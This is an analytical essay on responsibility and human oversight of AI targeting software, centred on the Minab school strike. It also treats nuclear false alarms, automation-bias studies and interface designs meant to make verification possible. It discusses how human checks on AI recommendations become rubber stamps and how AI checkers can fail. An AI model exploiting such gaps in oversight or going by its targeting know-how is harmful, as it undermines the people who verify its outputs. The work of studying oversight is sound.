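Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people who work with robot swarms in disasters, gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category she could not check. According to this paper, the danger is greatest where a rule requires a human in the loop but her approval amounts to a rubber stamp.

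One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open. The operators had other evidence that the valve was open, including a high temperature in the pipe behind it, but they were used to high readings there because of an earlier leak. They made mistakes, but the panel's designers had made those mistakes much more likely. Early public accounts still concentrated on the operators.

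Military operators don't always absorb the blame, as the Vincennes shows, and sometimes it disappears. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Intelligence officers trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency had identified the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the error didn't have the embassy's current address. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded in 2000 that the aircrew bore no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. Each conclusion is reasonable on its own, but together they excuse everyone who ordered or carried out the attack. The CIA dismissed one officer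 and disciplined six others.

The early statements that ordinary human error probably caused the Minab strike may be accurate, but "human error" could put the blame on either an analyst who failed to update an entry or the officials who left the databases unconnected for years.

### The people who could have opened the shutter

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in the 1990s that a person who depends on an information system must also see to it that conditions allow her to do her task without causing harm. He called this a meta-task responsibility. The officer has this duty long before any aircraft appears. She can report the shutter, ask how often the labels are wrong, or request another post. Once she has complained in writing and her superiors have ordered her to carry on, most of the duty passes to them, because they can change the conditions and she can't. An officer who learned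 about the shutter before volunteering could also have turned the job down.

The commander who sets the pace often has the weakest excuse. When he issues the order, he can work out the minutes per target and tell that nobody will check a particular target, even if he knows nothing else about it. He may still be justified if the enemy has set the deadline.

Responsibility for data is harder to assign, because many people handle a record and often nobody is in charge of it. Whether the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site did enough depends on whether she knew that planners wouldn't see her remarks. Whoever ran both her system and the main target database could have known this and acted on it. But if a different office ran each system and neither had the job of connecting them, the fault may lie with whoever divided the work.

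Designers can foresee some of their users' mistakes better than the users can. Palantir replied that spotting faulty intelligence wasn't its job. That may well be right under its contract, but it is less convincing as an account of moral responsibility. A company that knows its software never looks for stale records can predict that some users will take a missing warning as reassurance, and it could easily put a notice on the screen saying that the software doesn't check. But designers rarely know how fast a headquarters will work or what it will feed into the system. If Palantir had given such a notice and commanders had ignored it, the company would bear much less responsibility.

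The buyer decides what to test, what to pay for and whether to accept the product, and in the United States it now has more control over the product after delivery. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. No army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its software in the middle of a war. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would then have to persuade the government to act, so the government could hardly blame the company for leaving the system running.

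Blaming one of these people more does not mean blaming the others less. If two guards each leave a gate unlocked, the second guard's carelessness doesn't halve the first guard's blame. Percentages like Douer and Meyer's imply shares of a fixed total, which suits causal contribution better than blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends "distributed responsibility", in which several people share responsibility over the life of a system and others can trace what each of them did. If responsibility is shared but nobody can reconstruct who knew what, the outcome may be the same as in Belgrade.

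### Tracing a decision to someone who understood it

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they want people to keep over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018, with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system that would fire on a school as readily as on a barracks doesn't track the reason for sparing schools. Under the tracing condition, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, at least one person involved in the design or operation must understand what the system can do and be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it. According to the original paper, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), systems "not traceable to relevant understanding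 and endorsing by some human person" are not under meaningful human control.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces both conditions to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's mind to a system of people and machines.

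Tracking alone can't identify who is responsible. If a system reliably spares civilians, that doesn't show whose control it is under, because the reason to spare them applies to everyone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* considers this a real difficulty for any version of the theory that bases responsibility only on tracking.

The tracing condition is useful because it doesn't require the operator to be the person who understands the system. An engineer might know that the software confuses climbing airliners with fighters, and a general who has read the engineer's report might decide to use it anyway. The officer behind the shutter knows none of this, but the decision still traces to the general, so there is no gap in responsibility in this case.

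At Minab, some people familiar with the contracts knew that the government, not the software company, was responsible for the data. An analyst had noticed that the site had changed, and some commanders knew that the records were old. As far as published accounts show, nobody had all three pieces of the necessary understanding. On a strict reading, the tracing condition therefore fails, which means the system wasn't under meaningful human control even though people approved the target at several stages. This doesn't excuse the commanders who knew that the records were old.

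Others doubt that the military has a responsibility gap at all. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility is always present, and that nobody can hide it by pretending that no human made a decision. Similarly, NDTV reports that the revised US targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. This settles who holds responsibility, but whether a commander deserves blame for a particular error still depends on what he could have known.

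### The duty to do everything feasible

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. As Villar explains in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are not civilians or civilian objects. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers the duty part of customary law, which binds every state. Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

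Lawyers can read the rule in two ways when an interface leaves no room for checking. The narrow reading judges feasibility by what the person could do at the moment of decision. An officer who has only a symbol and one minute cannot feasibly check anything, so she complies by doing nothing. This rightly protects her, but if it is the whole of the law, it also means, oddly, that an army has less to verify when it shows its operators less.

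On the broader reading, the duty also covers earlier decisions by those who planned the attack, including the choice of system, staffing and timetable. If those choices made checking impossible, the planners can't use that as an excuse. It is hard to decide how far back the duty should reach. Every army could have bought better cameras, and if each missing camera counted as a violation, any poor country that defended itself would be in breach. A sensible limit might be to count only the measures that planners could have taken for that attack with the people and equipment they had. For a building in a fixed place, these would include getting a new photograph or postponing the strike.

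Villar takes a stronger position. She argues that decision-support systems which generate target profiles turn information into targets ready for attack and deprive operators of the context they need to judge whether an attack is lawful. Operators then cannot exercise due care, and their approval gives the system only the appearance of legitimacy. She exempts tools that merely present information. This distinction is helpful, but she probably draws it in the wrong place, because what matters legally is whether the operator can reach the evidence. A system that proposes a building and attaches yesterday's photograph leaves the operator better able to verify the target than one that shows an undated photograph and proposes nothing.

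Article 52 of the protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school or other normally civilian building is not serving a military purpose if there is doubt. This would protect schools well if planners knew which buildings were schools. The rule did little at Minab because the database listed the building as a naval facility, and someone who relied only on that entry would have had no doubt about its use.

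### The findings on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the failure to update the database and to confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It said US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The school had been open since 2016, and the mission found that it was readily identifiable from publicly available evidence. Amnesty International's dating of the wall supports the mission's view that the change was visible for years.

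*U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) is more accurate than headlines that state the crime as a fact, because the mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission can't prosecute anyone. National courts or the International Criminal Court (ICC) could use its findings, but the United States doesn't belong to the ICC. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the report.

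The legal argument depends on recklessness, meaning that someone knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission inferred from repeated hits on the school that it was the intended point of impact, and saw signs of recklessness in statements by Trump and Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm. The repeated hits are good evidence that someone aimed at the building, but they don't show that this person knew it was a school. The statements show the attitude of senior leaders, which is only indirect evidence of the state of mind of whoever approved this target. If CNN's account is right that senior commanders approved targets despite warnings about old records, it would be much stronger evidence of recklessness, because those commanders would have had a specific reason to doubt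 the records.

Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as a reckless failure of target verification and thinks the mission could have argued it more convincingly. A finding against "the United States" also combines state and individual liability. A state can breach the law through the combined failures of many officials, but a criminal court convicts individuals, and prosecutors must prove what each one knew. A planner who saw no warning would probably have a good defence, while a commander who overrode one might not. Courts also differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute ordinarily requires intent and knowledge.

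### A weapons policy that leaves out the software

The main US policy on autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, would not have covered the software that recommended the Minab target. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", which excludes a program that ranks buildings but doesn't fire anything, even if its ranking determines what a missile hits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the omission to a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgment because it only informs the decision.

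The government may soon change the directive, or may already have changed it. Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have updated the directive without publishing it, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine.

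Even an on-time update might not close the gap, because the memorandum does not require the new directive to include decision-support systems. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the current directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The memorandum does order a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems and a set of standard testing methods, and either could apply to targeting software.

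The gap has probably widened in one respect, because the same memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its associated guidance. That guidance barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and the estimates were overseen by trained staff. It was one of the few US rules that applied directly to decision-support software.

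Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover such software, with a legal review of each system as a "means or method of warfare" and logs that auditors can read. They also propose that the military name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to generate the target. This would prevent a repeat of Belgrade, where everyone could blame somebody else. But if the military names a junior officer who sees only a label and has 20 seconds to decide, the rule will create a moral crumple zone. The proposal would work better if it required the named person to have the power to delay the strike and order another look.

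## Designs that keep verification possible

An officer with the authority to order another check still needs evidence to examine and time to examine it. Designers and commanders can provide both, but only before an alert appears. Most of the ideas for doing so are old. Researchers have tried some of them in simulators, and missile-warning crews have relied on others since the Cold War, but almost no one has published measurements of how they work in today's targeting software. The case for several of them therefore rests on accidents they might have prevented.

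### The reading, its age and its source

The easiest measure is to display the evidence for each label beside it. For a radar track, that means the last few minutes of height and speed readings and the time of the latest one. For a building, it means the newest picture, its date, and the date when someone last confirmed what the building was for. The operator then doesn't spend time searching for the evidence.

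At Minab, people reviewed the target list shortly before the war, so their access to information mattered more than their attention. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Software could already make this comparison pixel by pixel, but people commonly used it only after someone had flagged an anomaly. A screen that always shows the oldest and newest pictures side by side would let reviewers compare them without first suspecting a problem.

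A display can show only the dates that the database holds. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Where a date is missing, the screen should show "unknown", because a hurried reader may take a blank to mean that nothing is wrong. "Last reviewed 2025" can also mislead if the reviewer only confirmed that a building's roof was still there, so the entry should record what the reviewer was looking for.

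Analysts also need a way to add their doubts to the record that planners will open. A comment box would be enough if the comments appeared beside the label. Five months after the strike, Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter asking the defense secretary what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows.

Each sentence written by a language model needs a link to the document behind it, and the link helps only if the document supports the sentence. When Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford checked four AI search engines in 2023, about a quarter of the citations did not fully support their sentences, and only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those products are now several generations old, but checking citations this way is still a good test of a new one. In the warehouse example, where eight reports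 repeated a ninth, the software should also group the reports by original source and list the documents that the summary left out.

Intelligence services have long graded information in a way that would suit such a display. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO forces use, an analyst grades the source's reliability from A to F and the claim's credibility from 1 to 6, where 1 means that independent sources have confirmed the claim. Software can easily lose these grades when it merges secret reports with public data. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a case in which an AI system with access to both led analysts to believe a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded it.

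All this takes up screen space. A crew tracking forty aircraft can't read forty histories, so the detail should open automatically only for tracks that someone might fire at.

### Testing the sensor

Hew proposes letting operators validate their sensors, which would show them how far to trust the system at the time, but not whether a particular label is right. A console could run a known signal through the radar and its software every few minutes and show the result. It could also compare current conditions with those in the system's tests.

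Accuracy can fall sharply outside the conditions in which a system was tested. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in adverse conditions. Newer versions are presumably better. But an operator who had seen only the 60% figure would have expected more than double the software's actual accuracy in bad weather. A label such as "Tested in snow: below 30%" would have been more useful to her than any overall score.

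Testing takes little of the operator's time, but it requires testers and trials in conditions that the maker may prefer to avoid. A machine can also process test signals as real ones, which happened twice in the American missile-warning system.

### Two sources for a nuclear warning

The United States built its missile warning system around two sources that work differently. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how satellites look for the infrared light of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars look for the missile itself several minutes later. Engineers call this dual phenomenology because the sources depend on different physical effects. Something that fools the satellite, such as a natural source of heat, should not fool the radar.

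False indications were routine. Over the 18 months to June 1980, the warning centre, NORAD, and the other command posts held 3,703 conferences, about seven a day, over sensor readings and adjustments that turned out to be harmless. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. In four cases doubt remained, and they brought in more senior people. They never reached the final stage, which would have included the president.

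One of those four occasions was 9 November 1979, when computers at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland all showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The three sites agreed, but they were all showing the output of one computer system, and the attack was a simulation. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape, while the National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion and attributes the alarm to software that simulated an attack.

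The officers checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had also failed to confirm the alarm six minutes after it began. By then, fighters had scrambled and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. Accounts differ on whether the bomber and missile crews also went on alert.

A faulty chip caused the next year's false alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews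 to start their engines, and his staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch.

Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that the sensors had detected nothing, the pattern of launches made no military sense, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. SAC could make the most important comparison, between the sensor data and NORAD's processed version, because it received some satellite and radar data directly. If software had fused both into a single symbol, the controller would have had nothing to compare. This is a strong reason to display conflicts between sources instead of having software resolve them and show only one result.

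NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and installed a display of its outgoing data, which it previously could not see. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, but now, under most conditions, they first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data. The Pentagon also barred the test computer from connecting to the main system without advance warning to everyone concerned. These measures reduced the danger but did not end it. About four years after the false warnings, auditors for the US Congress testified that false events had not stopped, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

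In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the second source was too slow to inform the duty officer's decision. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Ground radars could not confirm or refute this until any missiles had risen above the horizon. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false before the radars could check it. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, and he doubted the new system. He later said he had been far from certain. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

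Petrov's check was much weaker than the American ones, though he is often cited as proof of the value of human judgement. He compared the warning with his idea of how a war would start, and an American planner who knew of that idea could have exploited it by opening an attack with five missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter after the false alerts of June 1980 that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. The human safeguards worked in 1979 and 1980 because people could consult data that the fault had not affected.

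A second source is expensive, and it can raise doubts about a real attack. Hart and Goldwater worried that controllers who handled stray data well might have coped badly if a real attack had followed. An enemy might even try to cause such confusion. The screen should therefore show what each source can detect and when, so that an officer can tell whether a radar that shows no attack could have detected one yet.

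### Status and recommendation

A designer can show an operator the state of the world without recommending an action. This gives her a reason to read the evidence she has, although it does not give her any more evidence.

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had participants identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, using an aid that showed each aircraft's status, recommended an action, or did both. When the aid was right, all three versions helped about equally. When it was wrong, performance dropped least among people who had seen only the status. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found the same pattern with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Wrong information from either kind of display made the pilots perform worse than they did with no aid, especially when the display recommended an action.

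The study closest to modern targeting is Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in which participants paired enemy targets with friendly weapons using software that either organised the information or recommended pairings. Faulty recommendations reduced accuracy more than faulty information did. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that failures did markedly more harm once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. A review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and also found more automation bias when users were not shown how confident the machine was in each case.

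These were small experiments, mostly with students or with pilots in simulators, and the machines were far less capable than current ones. But the finding has held across different tasks. The main drawback of such designs is that they are slower, because the operator has to work out the action herself. When the machine is right, she may also choose a worse action than it would have recommended. The delay is probably too long for a battery with ten seconds to act, but a headquarters planning tomorrow's strikes has time for it.

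Removing the word "engage" from a display may change little if the label already implies it. If the rules permit an officer to fire at anything marked hostile inside ten miles, "hostile, nine miles" is effectively a recommendation to fire. A fairer status display would show what the software observed, such as "no reply to two warnings", and let the officer decide whether the contact is hostile.

### Explanations that raise approval

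Many proposals for keeping people in control call for software that explains its recommendations. In the Israeli replica study, *Black Box Warfare*, more detail closed the gap between approval rates for strikes proposed by the AI system and those proposed by intelligence officers. The abstract on Schneier on Security describes this as more thoughtful evaluation of the system's advice. That may be right, but a higher approval rate is weak evidence for it. A commenter there who went through the paper's tables notes that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy also approved more strikes, though vengefulness doesn't make anyone better at recognising a false target.

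Suppose a headquarters receives 900 sound recommendations and 100 false ones, and its officers approve 60% of each group. If the software added a fluent paragraph of reasons to each recommendation, they might approve 80% of each group. They would strike 180 more real targets and 20 more false ones, and 10% of their strikes would still be wrong. If the software instead attached the picture behind each recommendation, they might approve 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the false ones, and 4% of their strikes would be wrong. The approval rate for sound recommendations would be the same with either design, so nobody could use it alone to tell the two outcomes apart.

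Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments and also found clear gains only where explanations let people check the answer. A list of the features that most influenced the model's answer is therefore a poor use of the officer's screen, although it may help engineers repair the model.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Operators who have the evidence may still not use it. Jovchevski and colleagues want designers to add "epistemic friction", meaning small obstacles that make users think before accepting the machine's output. They propose two tools. A reflection machine prompts the user with questions about her decision, such as when anyone last saw this building in military use. A defeater is information that undermines or contradicts the machine's conclusion, such as a photograph of a football pitch beside the supposed naval facility.

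The best evidence for friction comes from outside the military. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that required more effort from users, for instance by having them answer before seeing the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did. People who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A headquarters that chose its software by staff preference would therefore probably pick a less effective design.

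A defeater is more useful than a question to an operator who can't otherwise check the information, because it gives her new evidence. A question only helps if she can answer it. The warnings on old target records before the Iran war were a form of friction, but if CNN's account is right, senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway because they were in a hurry.

People also get used to interruptions. A 2006 review found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. If a system asks "are you sure?" about every target, operators are likely to start answering yes out of habit. Designers can limit this by asking only when two sources disagree and by stating the disagreement in the question.

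### A second person

For some uses of facial recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance, the EU's AI Act forbids anyone to act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. This exception covers many of the cases where a false match would do most harm. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for rules of this kind, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could adopt the rule only voluntarily.

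When two people check the same information, it matters most that they check it separately. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews resisted automation bias no better than people working alone. Crews missed as many problems that the automation failed to flag and followed as many of its wrong instructions. The partners worked on the same task with the same displays, so the second person brought no independent evidence.

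A better arrangement gives the second reviewer different evidence or a different question, and has her record her view before she learns the first reviewer's. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did something like this, as they had the separate job of mapping where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials thought the programme, which the Trump administration ended in 2025, would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed. Some of these officials may have been biased in its favour.

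A second reviewer doubles the staff hours unless she reviews only some of the targets. The obvious ones to choose are those with old records or many people nearby.

### Approvals at the speed of checking

Defense One (2026) argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate the steps, and that Central Command evidently failed to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's data against imagery held by another agency. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats Minab as an example of what happens when systems turn outdated intelligence into decisions faster. If they are right, improving the display will not be enough, because operators will not have time to read it.

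A commander can keep verification possible by approving no more targets than analysts have time to check, which is their total available hours divided by the time per check. The limit can also account for targets that take different amounts of time. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets have fresh records that take five minutes each to confirm, and 600 have old records that take half an hour each. Checking the whole list would take about 333 hours, or 42 analysts working one eight-hour day. With only 20 analysts, the commander has 160 hours. He could approve all 400 targets with fresh records, which would take 33 hours to check, and about 250 of the others. The remaining 350 would wait for another day or be removed from the list.

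The limit works only if superiors respect it when they want more targets. A rule is harder to ignore than guidance if the software enforces it and blocks the release of any unchecked target unless a named officer gives a written reason. This would also leave a record that an inquiry could use.

Shereshevsky supports a limit for a different reason. He and Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies used to strike fewer than the law allowed partly because they couldn't find more. He contrasts a team that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates fifty a day. One response he and Shany discuss is to allow software-assisted strikes that would harm more than a set number of civilians only against high-value targets. Such a rule would leave fewer strikes to verify, though it wouldn't itself verify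 any of them. Shereshevsky admits that high-value targets would be hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

The main drawback is that some targets that would have mattered go unstruck. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had conflated speed and scale with military victory, and nine months after the first strikes the war with Iran had not ended. A single war, whose outcome has many causes, doesn't prove that fewer strikes would have achieved as much, but it weakens the assumption that every target removed from a list is a loss.

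### AI as the checker

After Minab, the US military used AI as part of its solution. *Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

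Whether such a check is independent depends on the data it uses. If the software rereads the old database entry and the old photograph, it can find a contradiction between them but cannot detect that both are out of date. If it compares the entry with last week's image or a public map, it has evidence from outside the database. The Decoder describes a proposal to cross-check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps, and Albergotti mentions a Reuters finding that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school. Even an automated check against those listings would have been independent, because they did not come from the target database.

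Suppose that five records in a list of 1,000 are wrong. A checker that uses fresh outside evidence catches four of them and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct records. Analysts then have about 104 flagged records to examine. At half an hour each, this takes 52 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list, and leaves one error among the roughly 896 unflagged records. If the checker had only the old evidence and caught one of the five, the analysts would do about the same amount of work and leave four errors on the list. The unflagged records would look equally safe to them in both cases.

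The screen needs to show which sources the check consulted, their dates, and how many planted errors the checker found in its last test. Without this information, "no anomalies found" could falsely reassure staff, as the missing flag reportedly did before Minab. Staff also need it because Maven now both recommends targets and reviews them. If the model recommending targets misreads a type of building, a reviewing model trained on similar pictures may well misread it too.

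An enemy can fake outside evidence by labeling a barracks as a clinic on a public map or spreading forged images. According to Homeland Security News Wire, AI makes such fakes easy to produce in bulk. A false sign of civilians should lead an analyst to spend half an hour checking again, whereas a false sign of soldiers could lead to a strike. It would therefore be reasonable to use public data to question a target but never to designate one.

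Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. Unless a person corrects the wrong entry, it will remain there for the next user, including one who doesn't use Maven.

### When waiting costs lives

The strongest objection to all these measures is that delay also leads to deaths. A launcher that escapes during a half-hour check may fire that night and kill people whose lives matter as much as those of the children killed in Minab.

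Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the target. As a rough example, suppose there is a 1 in 120 chance that an old record for a building is wrong, that 150 civilians would die if it is, and that a half-hour check would catch the mistake 80% of the time. Each check then saves one life on average. If the delay brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack from that building that kills 20 people, it leads to 0.02 deaths on average. Now suppose the target is a launcher in open country, with a 2% chance that it is really a truck with five people around it. The same check saves 0.08 lives on average. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the launcher fires during the half hour and kills 20 people, waiting leads to about two deaths on average. On these figures, the commander should strike the launcher at once but check the building before striking it.

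Planners can also schedule checks for a time when delay does no harm. Between 2017 and 2025, no lives depended on a quick answer about the Minab building. Crews can sometimes gain time with a reversible step, as SAC did in 1980 when it had bomber crews start their engines but not take off. Such precautions also carry risks, because an adversary who sees bombers preparing may begin its own preparations. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings, according to the National Security Archive.

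For a ship or battery under fire, any delay may be unsafe. In that case, the only useful checks are those the crew made beforehand and those that take a second or two to read.

### One alert screen, redesigned

The officer described at the beginning is at her warship's air-defence console. An aircraft 16 nautical miles away is flying towards her at 380 knots. The old screen and a redesigned one might show the following.

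| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Hostile | Unidentified. No answer to two warnings. Took off from an airport that airliners and fighters share |
| Height | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet, climbing for the last three minutes, with a small graph |
| Identification code | Military | Civilian code: six replies from this aircraft. Military code: one reply, distance not confirmed |
| Other sources | None | Frigate: "probably an airliner". Airline schedule: one flight, 27 minutes late. Conflict with military code |
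| Time | Engage within 57 seconds | Within range of the ship in 57 seconds if it carries a 10-mile missile, or 104 seconds if it carries a 5-mile one |
| Buttons | Fire, cancel | Fire, hold, call the frigate |

The old countdown was based on an assumption about the aircraft's missile that the officer could not see. Once she can see it, she may know from the morning's intelligence that aircraft in this area carry only the shorter-range weapon, which gives her 47 more seconds to call the frigate. With the graph, she doesn't have to compare numbers from memory. From the line about the military code, she can see that the code may have come from somewhere else.

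If the operator presses "fire" while her sources still disagree, the screen shows "Frigate reports a probable airliner. Fire?" A second press launches the missile. This confirmation takes a second or two and isn't required when the sources agree.

The new screen gives the operator more to read, which is dangerous when a dozen aircraft attack. The software could show the full panel only for the nearest unidentified aircraft and put one coloured mark on any other whose sources conflict. A greater worry is that the design relies on hindsight. Anyone who knows how the Vincennes came to shoot down an airliner can design a screen that would have prevented it, but the next accident will be different. The test therefore has to include errors the designer did not anticipate.

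### Planting false alerts

Airport security has planted false alerts for many years. Software inserts a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Supervisors learn how often each screener finds the planted weapons, which would be hard to learn from real weapons because they are so rare.

For the warship, the trial should be run in a simulator. Thirty officers could each handle 80 alerts on the old screen and 80 on the new one, with half the officers starting on the old screen. Of each 80 alerts, 60 would be real attackers. Ten would be harmless aircraft for which at least one source on the new screen contradicts the alert. The other ten would be harmless aircraft for which every source is wrong in the same way, so no officer could detect the error. People outside the design team would write the false alerts.

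This table shows invented results for the share of alerts that officers approve.

| | Real attackers | False, with contrary evidence | False, with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New screen lets officers check | 88% | 25% | 88% |
| New screen makes officers wary | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New screen makes officers trusting | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Only the second row shows a screen that works. A trial without the planted alerts would record only the first column, where the screen that makes officers trusting would score best. The last column is a check on the trial itself. If officers refuse many more of the aircraft in that column than real attackers, something other than the evidence on the screen must be letting them tell the two apart.

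Each screen would have 300 false alerts with contrary evidence. If officers approved 50% of them on one screen and 30% on the other, the difference would be about five times its standard error. The true standard error would be larger because one officer's decisions resemble each other. However, a quarter of the trial's alerts are false, and officers who notice will be more suspicious than they would be at sea. A second round should therefore use long, quiet watches in which perhaps one alert in fifty is false. The trial should also record the time to each decision and how many real attackers got within range, because a screen that protects airliners is no improvement if it leads to the loss of the ship.

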